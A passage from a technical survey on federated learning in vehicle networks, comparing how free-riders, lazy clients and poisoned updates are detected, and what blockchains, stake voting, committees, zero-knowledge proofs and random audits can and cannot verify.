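When the honest average stays the same from round to round, $s_t$ grows until it equals the full step $\bar\Delta$. Momentum methods deliberately carry over part of the previous step in much the same way. The replay does harm when the honest updates change direction, because it keeps pushing the model in the old direction.

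All of this assumes that the free-rider had no useful data, because the convergence proof compares the result with a model trained by the honest participants alone. If the only car with snow data stops training, extra rounds can't make up for the missing data. Slower learning can also leave the model permanently worse if training stops after a fixed number of rounds. These effects help explain why *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) reports that training usually converges despite free-riders but produces a worse model.

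### Why outlier filters miss free-riders

Early in training, an unchanged model can be easy to spot. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, an update of 0 stands out. But as the model improves, the vehicles' updates have less in common and depend more on the differences between their data.

Suppose each honest update is a shared part $\mu$ plus an independent part of its own, with average squared length $v$. The average squared distances are then:

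- between two honest updates: $2v$
- between an honest update and an unchanged model: $v+\lVert\mu\rVert^2$

When $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is smaller than $v$, the unchanged model is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. Krum would then tend to choose the free-rider's update, and the global model would not change in that round. Clustering and Isolation Forest would also tend to treat an update so near the centre as normal.

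A server can reject updates that are exactly zero, but adding a little noise defeats that check while leaving the update near the centre. A replayed update can also pass a comparison with a trusted update, because it points in the direction the model has recently been moving. Lin and colleagues note that a test on held-back data doesn't help much either if it only checks for a drop in performance.

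### Early anomaly detection

Lin and colleagues built a detector called STD-DAGMM, in which a neural network compresses each update and then reconstructs it. A statistical model scores how unusual the compressed version and the reconstruction error are. The detector also uses the standard deviation of the update's entries, since these often vary less in replayed updates than in honest ones.

The detection method was tested with 100 participants training a model to recognize handwritten digits. A single free-rider stood out clearly, whether it sent random numbers or a replay. When 20 free-riders sent replays with well-chosen noise, no threshold could separate them all from the honest participants.

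Later tests of STD-DAGMM were less favourable. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) measured detectors by their F1 score, which combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and is 1 at best. With ten free-riders among 100 participants, STD-DAGMM scored between 0.29 and 0.71, depending on how the free-riders fabricated their updates. With 40, it scored 0.05 or less.

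### Checking for traces of real data

Recasens and colleagues looked for evidence of training instead of signs of cheating. They adapted privacy attacks, which are methods for inferring what data went into a model, to build four tests:

- **Error on planted examples.** The server sends every vehicle the same 100 labelled examples, with a new set each round, and the vehicle must train on them as well as its own data. The server then measures the error of the returned model on those examples.
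- **Direction of planted examples.** The server checks whether the update points more towards the planted examples than towards similar ones that it didn't send.
- **Consistency.** The server estimates the mix of labels in a vehicle's data from its update, then compares the estimate with the one from the previous round. Free-riders tended to change by an unusual amount.
- **Diversity.** The server checks how well a blend of the fleet's average mix and a perfectly even mix can reproduce the vehicle's estimated mix. It fits free-riders better than honest vehicles.

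The table gives F1 scores for one free-rider among eight participants on CIFAR-10. The free-rider made its update the same size as the honest ones.

| Test | Even data | Moderately uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on planted examples | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Direction of planted examples | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
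| Size of the update only | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Recasens and colleagues say their tests match or beat simpler ones in nearly all scenarios, but on moderately uneven data, the update's size alone did better than all four of their tests. Their tests had a clearer advantage on a 100-class version of the task, where their diversity test scored at least 0.98 at every level of unevenness.

The direction test worked well with 100 participants and evenly distributed data. It scored at least 0.90 even with 40 free-riders, because it checks each vehicle separately and doesn't need an honest majority. A free-rider that trained only on the planted examples passed this test, but the error test still distinguished it from honest participants.

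On a road, planted examples would use some of the few seconds a car has in range. The consistency test needs a car to report at least twice. The label tests also raise a privacy problem because they estimate what a car has seen. When honest participants added noise to protect their data, the direction test's score fell to about 0.2. The diversity test still scored about 0.9 against the free-rider in the table, but 0.39 or less against a noisy replay.

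### Simulating the free-rider

A server knows which global models it has sent out, so it can work out what a replay would look like. Nakamura's 2026 detector, S2-WEF, is based on this idea. Each participant sends a table along with its update. For every weight in the model's second-last layer, the table counts the local training steps in which that weight changed by more than the average. The server then works in four steps:

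1. Build the table that a replay would produce from the last two global models.
2. Give each participant one score for how closely its table matches the simulated one and another for how far it differs from the other participants' tables.
3. Use the two scores to sort participants into two groups. If the groups aren't clearly separate, accuse nobody.
4. Label the more unusual group as free-riders only if at least half its members exceed the limit for one of the scores.

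An older detector summed each participant's tables over all rounds, so a few honest rounds could hide later cheating. The new one checks each round separately.

Nakamura also designed an attack that is harder to detect. An ordinary replay can be detected because every count in its table is either zero or the maximum. The adaptive version builds the fake update in small steps, one for each local training step the vehicle should have done. Each step adds an equal part of the last global change and a little fresh noise, and the free-rider fills in the table as it goes. Against this attack on unevenly divided handwritten digits, the older detector scored an F1 of 0.008, even without adding up past tables, while S2-WEF scored 0.99.

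Nakamura tested five fabrications on four datasets, each with even and uneven data. One of the ten participants began free-riding in the third round. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 settings and 0.86 in the other.

With no free-riders present, the detector wrongly flagged 8.8% of participants on one dataset and 9.7% on another, or about one vehicle in a round of ten. This may be tolerable if a flagged vehicle only has its update discarded, but not if it loses a deposit.

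It is unclear whether catching the free-rider improved the model, because there is no accuracy figure for a free-rider without the detector. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% with no free-riders and no detector, and 89.7% with one free-rider and the detector.

Nakamura acknowledges that a participant could train honestly for a while and learn to forge realistic tables. The simplest attack might be to resend an old honest table with a fake update, because the scores depend only on the tables and the method doesn't check that a table and an update belong together. Choosing a different layer at random each round would make forgery harder. The method is also designed for a small, stable group of organisations, and the work it requires grows with the square of the number of participants.

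### Lazy clients and the ledger

Putting updates on a ledger creates an easier way to cheat. In BLADE-FL, a design without a central server, every participant trains a model, broadcasts it to the others and then competes to add the next block. In *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) describe "lazy clients", participants that can skip the training, copy a model someone else has shared, and add noise to hide the copying. A lazy client can also use the time it saves to compete for blocks, which earns rewards.

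Copying also distorts the average. If six of 20 participants copy the same vehicle, that vehicle's update counts seven times and makes up 35% of the average instead of 5%. Any useful data the six have of their own also goes unused.

In *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with 20 participants, six of them lazy, and unevenly divided data. Accuracy fell by 22.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 19.6% on CIFAR-10. These losses are much larger than the slowdown that Fraboni and colleagues found, probably because the lazy participants withheld data and training time was fixed.

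A follow-up by Li, Shao and colleagues (2021), *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)*, found less damage, again with 30% of 20 participants lazy. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.8% on handwritten digits and from 54.9% to 46.3% on Fashion-MNIST. With 10% lazy participants, it hardly changed. But for Fashion-MNIST with 20% lazy participants and apparently identical settings, the paper reports both 48.9% and 57.4%, and the second figure is higher than the result with no lazy participants. Lazy participants probably lower accuracy, but these experiments don't establish by how much.

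The noise can do more harm than the copying. In the follow-up's bound on the loss, the copying term grows with $r/m$ and the noise term with $\sqrt{r}/m$, where $r$ of the $m$ participants are lazy. With six lazy participants out of 20, these ratios are 0.30 and 0.12. Li and colleagues conclude that copying matters more. But when they raised the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.3, with 20% of participants lazy, accuracy on digits fell from 78.4% to 50.9%.

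### Markers that expose a copy

Ma and colleagues proposed that each vehicle hide a marker in its update. The marker $p$ is a long sequence of numbers that looks random to everyone else, with one number for each of the model's $L$ weights. The vehicle adds it to its update before broadcasting. When another update $u$ arrives, the vehicle calculates

$$c=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}p_j\,u_j.$$

If $u$ is unrelated to the marker, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and $c$ is close to zero. If $u$ is a copy, it contains the marker and $c$ is large. Adding random noise to the copy doesn't hide the marker well, because the noise mostly cancels in the sum too. The vehicle can then publish its marker so that others can repeat the calculation.

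Stronger markers made copies easier to detect:

| Power of the weights relative to the marker | Copies detected, Fashion-MNIST | Copies detected, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| 4 times | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 2 times | 99.9% | 99.6% |

With the middle setting, the markers recovered 18 of the 22.1% lost on Fashion-MNIST and 13.8 of the 19.6% lost on CIFAR-10. A typical marker value at that setting is half the size of a typical weight, but averaging 20 independent markers reduces that ratio to about 11%.

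Ma and colleagues don't report how often the test wrongly flags an honest vehicle. A dishonest vehicle might also be able to frame an honest one by copying its update, making up a marker that matches both versions, and claiming to be the original author. Requiring vehicles to publish a hash of their marker before anyone broadcasts an update would prevent this. Markers only detect copying, so they can't expose a free-rider that generates its update from noise.

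### Hiding updates until everyone has committed

A simpler remedy is to prevent vehicles from seeing one another's updates until they have committed to their own. In *PoFEL* (2023), each participant first publishes a hash of its model combined with a random number, and reveals both only after the commitment stage ends. *PoCQ* (2026) likewise starts the reveal step only once the block of commitments has closed. A vehicle that waits to see another's update is then too late to commit to a disguised copy. It could copy the other vehicle's hash and later repeat what that vehicle reveals, but the identical hashes on the ledger would expose it.

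This doesn't stop a vehicle from reusing updates revealed in earlier rounds. In *BF-Meta* (2024), the server compares each submission with the participant's previous one on the blockchain, which catches an exact repeat. Changing a single weight would defeat a test for exact matches. An ordinary server could make the same comparison by keeping each vehicle's last upload. It could also prevent copying without the commitment stage, provided that vehicles encrypt their uploads and the server keeps them private.

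## What can a smart contract check, and who runs the check?

A smart contract can compare two hashes without access to the model behind them. Judging whether an update is good requires someone to have the update itself, and often some test data too, and designs differ mostly in who that person or machine is.

### From the car to the ledger

Tahera, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BlocksecRT-DETR*, describe a typical system, in which cars and roadside cameras learn to detect objects in street scenes. Before training, a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for identities) gives each car a signing key. Each round then has five steps:

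1. The car trains the model, signs its update and sends it to every roadside unit.
2. Each roadside unit checks the signature and discards any second update from the same car.
3. Each unit averages the remaining updates and calculates the hash of the result.
4. The units compare hashes. If a majority have the same one, that model becomes the new global model.
5. The units record the hash on the ledger, store the model elsewhere and send it to the cars.

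The signature shows that a registered car sent the update, but not which car. A unit can detect when the same car signs twice in one round, but can't link a car's signatures across rounds. This avoids the privacy problem with identification certificates, but still relies on the authority to give each car only one key.

Step 4 could easily fail on the road, because the hashes match only if the units received exactly the same updates and added them up in the same way. If a car drives off after reaching two of three units, the third will have a different hash. To prevent this, the units would first have to agree on a list of updates that they all hold.

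No step in this process checks the quality of an update. Tahera and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly signed but poisoned update can get through, and their experiments include no attackers. The limit of one update per car bounds only the number of updates, although Tahera and colleagues argue that it strictly bounds each car's influence. In the earlier ten-car example, a single update of −19 moved the model backwards.

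### What consensus establishes

Consensus makes all participants adopt the same ledger history (*The Implications of Decentralization in Blockchained Federated Learning*, 2023). That history can show which key signed a model update, which block recorded it, and that the agreed rule produced the recorded result. It can't show that the car trained on real data or that the update improves the model.

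If the agreed rule is a filter, consensus also preserves the filter's mistakes. A contract running Multi-Krum could reject the honest car with snow data, and every copy of the ledger would record the same wrong decision.

The usual consensus protocols need more than two thirds of the members to be honest, so a group of four can tolerate one dishonest member and a group of three can tolerate none. Tahera and colleagues assume that their system tolerates any dishonest minority, which would allow one dishonest unit among the three they used for most of their timings. Tolerating any minority requires stronger assumptions about message delivery than the usual protocols make.

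### Where the check can run

A contract can run the filter itself, but every party that maintains the ledger then repeats the calculation, so each needs the complete updates. The median or Krum could run this way. A test on held-out data is harder, because the test data would have to be visible to everyone, including attackers, who could adjust their updates until they passed.

The survey *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contract for drones. Base stations and roadside nodes maintain the contract, which combines the models once enough have arrived or a time limit has passed, so a drone that loses its connection doesn't hold up the round.

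Roadside validators can instead run the check before they write anything to the ledger. They have mains power, stay in one place, and can keep test data private. *TITAN-FedAnil+* (2026) uses the same arrangement for businesses. A group of reputable companies clusters the updates and excludes outliers from the next block. The participants have to trust most of these companies and let them see the updates.

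A committee spreads the work of checking updates among the participants. In *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (2024), committee members score each update on their own data and the median score is used, so one extreme score has little effect. *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) changes the committee every cycle and bars members from serving twice in a row, to make collusion harder.

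Rotating the committee also gives attackers more chances to win a majority. Suppose 30% of a large fleet is malicious and each round has a random committee of five. Malicious members have a 16% chance of a majority in each round, and are almost certain to win at least one over 30 rounds. With 15 members, the chance falls to 5% per round but is still 79% over 30 rounds. If only 10% of the fleet is malicious, a committee of 15 is safe for practical purposes. Cai and colleagues likewise judge that one such rotating design works only when few nodes are malicious. Even one round with a malicious majority can do serious harm, because a single scaled update can install a backdoor.

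The last option is to run the check off the ledger and record only the result. *Nautilus* (Wu et al., 2026) keeps heavy computation off the ledger and uses the ledger to store commitments, digests of updates and verdicts. In *Blockchain for Federated Learning in the Internet of Things* (Javed, Zeydan and colleagues, 2025), one program receives the updates, another scores them and a third combines them, while the ledger holds hashes and reputation scores. If the scoring program produces a false score, the ledger stores it permanently.

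| Where the check runs | Who must be honest | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the contract | Enough of the parties maintaining the ledger | Complete updates; any test data becomes visible to all of them |
| Roadside validators | Enough of the validators | Updates, and private test data for some filters |
| Rotating committee | A majority in every round | Updates, and usually each member's own test data |
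| Off the ledger | Whoever runs the check, unless others can repeat it | Whatever the filter needs |

### A vote on how the car drives

In *Secure FLOATING* (Khan and Ozbay, 2025), nearby vehicles vote on a car's announced path rather than its model update. Each car announces where it intends to be over the next few seconds. Its neighbours predict its path and endorse the car if their prediction is close enough to the announcement. The global model includes a car's update only if at least 51% of the neighbours endorse the car.

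This can catch a car that lies about its path, but not one that drives as announced and sends a poisoned update. In a simulation of Brooklyn traffic, about 75% of the nodes were endorsed when half were sending false paths. If that figure covers all nodes, as Khan and Ozbay's wording suggests, at least half of the attackers must have been endorsed, though the two present the result as robustness. Their study doesn't cover collusion or fake identities.

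### Stake-based aggregation

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, built a system whose participants judge model quality. They simulated 50 participants, each starting with 64 tokens. In every round, a random 10% are proposers, who train the model, and the other 90% are voters. Both groups must stake tokens.

The contract first averages the proposers' models into a candidate. Each voter downloads the candidate and tests it on private data. If voter $k$ measures a score of $s_k^t$ in round $t$, it votes to accept when

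$$s_k^t \ge (1-\epsilon)\,s_k^{t-1}.$$

With the tolerance $\epsilon$ set to 0.05, a voter accepts a drop of up to 5% from its previous score. The candidate becomes the global model only if more voters accept than reject. Otherwise the contract discards it and all the proposers lose their stakes. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winning side. A participant that can't afford its next stake has to leave.

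The malicious participants trained on wrong labels while keeping their weights close to the previous global model. One experiment predicted loan defaults, with data split evenly. The other detected ten diseases in 60,000 chest X-rays, with data split unevenly. The table gives accuracy for the loans and AUROC for the X-rays. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

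| Malicious share | Loans, plain averaging | Loans, with voting | X-rays, plain averaging | X-rays, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, plain averaging scored 0.975 on loans and 0.695 on X-rays. Voting therefore recovered most of the loss when many participants were malicious, but made little difference when 10% were.

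Everyone who voted in these comparisons voted honestly, including the malicious participants. Dong and colleagues justify this with a proof that dishonest voting loses tokens on average. The proof gives an average loss of 0.31 stakes per vote, assuming that every malicious share of the voters, from none to all, is equally likely. It also assumes that attackers care about their tokens, but an attacker who wants to ruin the model might accept losing them. In a separate test with honest proposers, voters who always voted dishonestly lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds.

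The vote covers the combined model, so it can't identify who poisoned it. If 40% of participants are malicious, a group of five proposers has on average two attackers and three honest members, and all five lose their stakes if the model is rejected. In the X-ray experiment, a stake was 32 tokens, so two rejected rounds with no reward in between would empty a new account. Dong and colleagues found that high stakes could shorten the time honest proposers survived.

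The experiments also don't compare voting with Krum, the median or any other filter. An ordinary server could send out the candidate, count the votes and keep the token balances, so the table is evidence for the voting rule but provides little evidence that the ledger helps.

### When validators collude or have the wrong data

At the 40% setting, at most 20 of the 45 voters are malicious, three short of a majority. They could still approve a poisoned model if three honest voters missed the damage, or block a good one if three honest voters happened to measure a drop.

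Honest voters can approve a bad model when most of them lack the data to detect its fault. Suppose only three of 45 cars have pictures of snow, and a candidate model can no longer recognise snow-covered roads. The other 42 cars find no problem with their own pictures, so the model wins by 42 votes to three, and the three cars that voted correctly lose their stakes. The X-ray experiment avoided this situation because Dong and colleagues chose the ten most common diseases so that every participant could have examples of each.

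A backdoor would also pass if no voter's test data contained the trigger. Slow damage could pass too, because each voter compares the model with the previous round's. Ten successive drops of 4% would each be within the tolerance, but together they would cut the score by a third.

Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya (2025), in their survey *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, describe a related design called Proof of Quality, in which the participant with the most accurate model leads the round. Participants measure their own accuracy on shared test data and sign the result. The signature identifies who reported the accuracy, but others would need the model and the data to check it. They warn that attackers may corrupt the test data or tune a model to score well on it.

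Votes based on private data have a further weakness, which *PoCQ* tries to remove: nobody else can repeat the test, so a dishonest vote looks the same as an honest one from a voter with unusual data. In this system validators compare updates with one another and publish the numbers behind each vote:

1. Each participant publishes the size of its update in every weight matrix of the model. The test model had four.
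2. The hash of the previous block determines which validators receive which updates, so participants can't choose their own judges.
3. A validator divides each published size by the median size among the other updates it holds. Too many ratios outside a set range lead to rejection.
4. It also rejects an update that points against the median direction of the others.
5. It publishes its vote with the ratios and the direction score.

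Anyone can recompute the ratios, because the sizes are public. Checking the direction score requires the updates themselves, so a participant whose update was rejected can demand that the validator disclose those updates. A validator caught publishing false values loses its place permanently, but an honest participant with unusual data faces only a suspension, because a statistical anomaly doesn't prove cheating.

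The method withstood nine dishonest validators out of 20 but failed against a dishonest majority. Its rules also let only a rejected participant challenge a vote, so if a colluding validator invents a good direction score for a poisoned update, nobody has both the right and a reason to object. Recomputing a vote shows only that the validator followed the rule, and the rule may still reject the car with snow data.

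### Storing hashes instead of models

A ledger copies each entry to many machines, and models are large. Rangwala and colleagues give the size of a ResNet-50 image model as about 100 MB, while public blockchains generally limit a transaction to a few hundred kilobytes. The ledger that Javed, Zeydan and colleagues used allows 32 KB. An update with a million weights takes 4 MB, which is 125 times that limit.

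In *LiteChain*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between storing models and storing hashes. The next table adds figures from two of the systems above.

| What the ledger stores | Size of one model or update | Space on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| One update from each of 50 participants (Dong and colleagues) | 587 KB | 28.7 MB |
| A complete model, 50 devices (Chen and colleagues) | 26.3 MB | 147 MB per round |
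| Hashes and records, 50 devices (Chen and colleagues) | 26.3 MB | 30 KB per round |
| Hashes and signatures, 25 participants (Tahera and colleagues) | 83.7 MB | 11.7 KB after 15 rounds |

The complete model grew from 26.3 MB to 147 MB because the ledger had to split it across many blocks and attach signatures to them. After 100 rounds, storing models used 14.4 GB. LiteChain, which stores hashes and deletes old records every 20 rounds, used 0.6 MB.

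A car can use a hash to check a model file but not to recover a lost one, so somebody still has to store the models. Many systems use IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds files by their hash. Some also use a Merkle tree, which hashes each part of the model, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. A car can then check a single layer without downloading the rest. But if the system deletes old models to save space, as TITAN-FedAnil+ does, nobody can later rerun a filter on those rounds.

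### A small ledger still needs a good check

LiteChain combines this compact ledger with checks in two places. It groups nearby devices, such as cars in a car park, into clusters, and each cluster elects a head. The head tests every model on a small sample of data, averages those that pass and sends the result to the other heads. They repeat the test, and more than two thirds must approve before the hash goes on the ledger.

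A model passes if its accuracy is better than random guessing, which is 10% for the ten image classes in the experiments. This check can catch a model trained entirely on wrong labels, but a poisoned model with 60% accuracy would pass.

The experiment used 300 devices, and the malicious ones replaced each label with the next one in the list. As the malicious share rose from zero to 40%, LiteChain's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on evenly divided data and 17 on unevenly divided data. A simpler blockchain system with plain averaging lost 23 and 31 points. Chen and colleagues attribute LiteChain's advantage to the test, which the heads run off the ledger before they average any updates.

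### Delay on the road

The cryptography is fairly quick. Tahera and colleagues estimated 27.8 milliseconds to sign an update and 35.6 to verify one, and put the ledger's total overhead at 400 milliseconds per round. Their simulator divides the updates among the roadside units, but in their protocol every unit receives every update. If three units each checked all 25 updates, verification alone would take 890 milliseconds. In PoCQ, checking took about 125 milliseconds per validator and added about 8% overhead to a round.

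Reaching agreement can take longer. Javed, Zeydan and colleagues recorded updates from 20 simulated devices on a private IOTA Tangle ledger. Confirmations typically took two to four seconds, but some took 10 to 16. The ledger finalises entries about every ten seconds, so an entry that just misses one cycle waits for the next. The ledger handled about two transactions per second. Both ledger nodes ran on one computer, so a real network would probably add delay.

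A car can sometimes hand its update to a roadside unit and drive on without waiting for confirmation, so that only the next global model arrives late. But if cars must commit to a hash of their updates before revealing them, each car has to stay in contact until its commitment is final. A 16-second confirmation would leave four seconds of a 20-second contact for the upload.

The upload may be the bigger problem. One car needs 33 megabits per second to send an 83.7 MB model in 20 seconds, and the 400-millisecond figure doesn't include this transfer.

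### Outdated copies and forks

A car that keeps its own copy of the ledger falls behind whenever it loses contact. Suppose two cars both have the ledger up to block 50, then each meets a different group of vehicles and adds its own block 51. The ledger now has a fork, meaning two valid continuations of the same history. Bitcoin-style systems keep the longer branch and drop the other, so they could discard honest updates only because a car was out of range.

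*A Blockchain based Federated Learning for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (2021) avoids this with two types of block. A leader, such as a roadside unit, adds keyblocks one after another to form the main chain. Vehicles add microblocks, which hold their own transactions, in parallel with that chain. In the example, both cars' entries become microblocks, so neither is lost.

One leader extends the main chain to keep it in order, so the design gives up some decentralisation to tolerate poor connections. It keeps every entry, but some updates may not be useful, because a car that was out of contact may have trained an old version of the global model. LiteChain handles a similar problem by giving older models less weight, so that a model three rounds old counts half as much as a new one.

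### What the ledger reveals

Anyone who can read a ledger of updates could estimate the mix of labels in each car's data, as the free-rider tests of Recasens and colleagues do. An ordinary server also sees the updates, but a ledger exposes them to everyone who holds a copy and makes them hard to delete.

Storing only hashes hides the weights from most readers, but whoever runs the filter still needs to see them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that committee members in LiteChain could infer private information from the models they check. A challenge in PoCQ reveals the updates of uninvolved participants as well as the disputed one. The record can also expose a car's movements if it lists the car's identifier with a roadside unit and a time.

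Khan and Ozbay protect updates with secret sharing. Each car splits its update into random-looking pieces that add up to the original and gives the pieces to different neighbours, so the group can calculate the total without seeing any single update. As with secure aggregation, the group can't use most filters unless it runs them under multiparty computation.

### When a signed log is enough

A single operator can keep a log with most of the same properties. The operator links the entries by hash, as in a blockchain, signs each one and gives the car a receipt. If the operator later changes or deletes an entry, the car can prove it. If the operator also publishes the updates and the filter's code, anyone can repeat the calculation.

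Participants who already trust that operator to admit cars, run the filter and keep the records get the same assurance from this as from a ledger. A ledger gives no more assurance if all its validators belong to one carmaker, because the company could change every copy. The extra copies protect against a broken machine, but ordinary backups do too.

A dishonest operator could refuse to log an update or show different versions of the log to different cars. Cars can detect conflicting versions by comparing the latest hash with one another or with an outside witness, but they can't force the operator to log an update. A ledger helps most when several carmakers or cities train a model together and none will let another keep the only record or decide alone whose updates count. They still have to agree on a filter, and it will make the same mistakes on a ledger as on a server.

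## Can a vehicle prove that it trained as instructed?

Filters and votes check an update's values or its effect on a test score. A cryptographic proof could instead show how the update was computed. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover writes a computation as a list of equations and convinces a verifier that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing those numbers. In principle, a car could prove that its update came from ten passes over 600 of its own pictures without revealing any of them.

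These proofs are usually quick to check but slow to make. One step of ordinary neural-network training takes billions of equations, according to Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, so most systems prove something smaller. Their proofs support three different claims:

| Claim | What a valid proof rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator applied the stated rule | Dropped updates, an invented global model | The rule lets a poisoned update through |
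| The vehicle performed the stated computation | A made-up or scaled update | The vehicle trained correctly on poisoned data |
| The data met a stated condition | Data that breaks the condition | False data that satisfies it |

None of the three implies that the data is accurate. A car could label all its pictures of standing water "dry road", commit to them, and train exactly as instructed. It could then prove that it did the training and used at least 600 pictures, but the model would still learn to mistake water for dry road. A car with a miscalibrated sensor would also pass. George, Mishra and Abidin (2026) acknowledge in *PoCoFL* that their system proves properties of data that a participant has committed to but cannot show that the data is "genuine or representative".

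### Proving that the filter ran correctly

Proofs are most useful against a dishonest aggregator. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter in which the aggregator must prove every step.

The filter checks whether each update points in roughly the same direction as the rest. Let $u_i$ be participant $i$'s update, rescaled to length 1, and let $\bar u$ be the sum of all the rescaled updates. The filter keeps update $i$ if

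$$\frac{\bar u\cdot u_i}{\lVert\bar u\rVert}\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Division and square roots are awkward to prove, so the aggregator proves an equivalent statement without them:

$$(\bar u\cdot u_i)^2\ge\tau^2\lVert\bar u\rVert^2\quad\text{and}\quad \bar u\cdot u_i\ge 0.$$

Lesaignoux and colleagues rejected the median and Krum because sorting and pairwise distances would make the proofs much larger. A round has four steps:

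1. Each participant publishes a signed commitment to every weight of its update and sends the update itself to the aggregator.
2. At a deadline, the set of commitments becomes final.
3. The aggregator publishes the new model with proofs that it computed the similarities, applied the threshold and averaged the surviving updates correctly.
4. Anyone can check the proofs against the full set of commitments. If the aggregator left out a participant, the check fails.

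The commitments need a public record that nobody can alter. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a blockchain, but note that participants who know one another could use a broadcast channel instead.

Like consensus, the proofs don't correct the filter's mistakes. In the earlier example with one snow car among ten, the updates add up to (9, 1). Each dry-road car's update has a similarity of 0.99 to this sum, while the snow car's has 0.11. With a threshold of 0.903, the value used in the timing tests, the aggregator rejects the snow car's update and proves that it followed the rule. The proofs also hide which updates were rejected, so the snow car never finds out and can't object.

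In accuracy tests on handwriting, tweets and an artificial dataset, 10% to 40% of participants were malicious and used one of six attacks. The filter's accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than that of plain averaging without an attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum 4.1, although Krum was given the true number of attackers. The same group's earlier filter, FLAegis, lost only 1.8, but its steps are impractical to prove. Making the filter provable therefore reduced accuracy by about 0.9 points. The proofs don't change which updates the filter keeps, so any protection in these results comes from the filter.

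The filter also checks only the direction of each update, and the final average restores the update's original length. An attacker could therefore scale up an update that points roughly the right way and still pass the filter, but none of the six tested attacks did this. The design also assumes that at most half of the participants are malicious, and it lets the aggregator see every update.

Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that with 100 participants and 100,000 weights, the aggregator would need 108 seconds to make the proofs and a verifier would need 9 seconds to check them. With 1,000 participants and a million weights, making the proofs would take 30 minutes and checking them 14 minutes. A server could do this work between rounds if the rounds were far apart.

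The commitments are a bigger burden on the car. On the type of curve used for these estimates, each commitment takes about 33 bytes, so a 4 MB update with a million weights needs 33 MB of commitments. With 100 cars, the public record would grow by 3.3 GB per round, losing the space that other systems save by storing only hashes.

### Proving that a car took part

The weakest useful claim about a vehicle is that it took part in training. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) lets participants prove this later without revealing who they are, for example to claim part of the model's earnings. The participants jointly sign each new global model, and the server gives them a secret key. To prove that it took part, a participant shows the signature and demonstrates that it holds the key. The system needs no public ledger. It added 0.97 seconds to a training round, and a proof took 0.06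 seconds.

İşler and colleagues assume that nobody poisons the model, and their proof doesn't cover training, so a free-rider that sends a fabricated update receives the same signature and key as everyone else. Because all participants in a round get identical credentials, one of them could pass a copy to a car that didn't take part.

### Nautilus: a schedule on the ledger and random audits

Nautilus, the vehicular system by Wu et al., aims to prove that a car followed its instructions. Those instructions differ from car to car, since a car with a slow connection can't send as much as one with a fast connection. A round works as follows:

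1. The roadside unit sorts the vehicles into nine groups by bandwidth and computing power. It assigns each vehicle a number of training passes, a share of entries to send, and a precision of 8, 16 or 32 bits per entry.
2. It records a hash of this schedule on the ledger before sending the schedule out.
3. Each vehicle trains, compresses its update and sends it to the roadside unit. A hash of the update and the settings the vehicle says it used go on the ledger.
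4. The ledger checks that those settings match the schedule and provisionally accepts the update.
5. The system picks 5% of the updates at random and demands a zero-knowledge proof from their senders. A vehicle that fails loses its update and some of its reputation, and the system can ban it.

The hash of the schedule prevents the roadside unit from later changing the schedule or denying that it issued it, but doesn't show that the schedule was fair. It also doesn't stop a car from pretending to have a slow connection, getting a lighter assignment, and then truthfully proving that it completed the work. Yet Wu et al. cite the problem of false claims about resources as a reason for building the system.

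The proof covers only a counter of training passes, a hash of the entries sent and the number of bits per entry. Leaving out the training arithmetic keeps the proof under 10,000 equations, and according to Wu et al., a mid-range vehicle chip can produce it in three to five seconds. But the design doesn't check that the counter reflects actual training. A free-rider could set the counter to the assigned number, invent entries in the right format and hash them, and a poisoner could follow every instruction while training on corrupted data.

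### How often would an audit catch a cheat?

If the system audits each update with probability $p$ and a vehicle cheats in $R$ rounds, the chance of at least one audit in those rounds is

$$P=1-(1-p)^R.$$

Wu et al. use $p=5\%$ and $R=100$, which gives $1-0.95^{100}=99.4\%$. Few cars will stay near a roadside unit for 100 rounds, and the probability is much lower for short visits:

| Rounds in which the vehicle cheats | Chance of an audit |
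|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

To have a 99% chance of catching a cheating car that stays for only five rounds, the system would have to audit 60% of all updates. It could instead count a car's rounds across many roadside units together, but only if the car keeps one identity. If the system audits 5% of updates, an attacker who needs only one accepted update to install a backdoor escapes 95% of the time.

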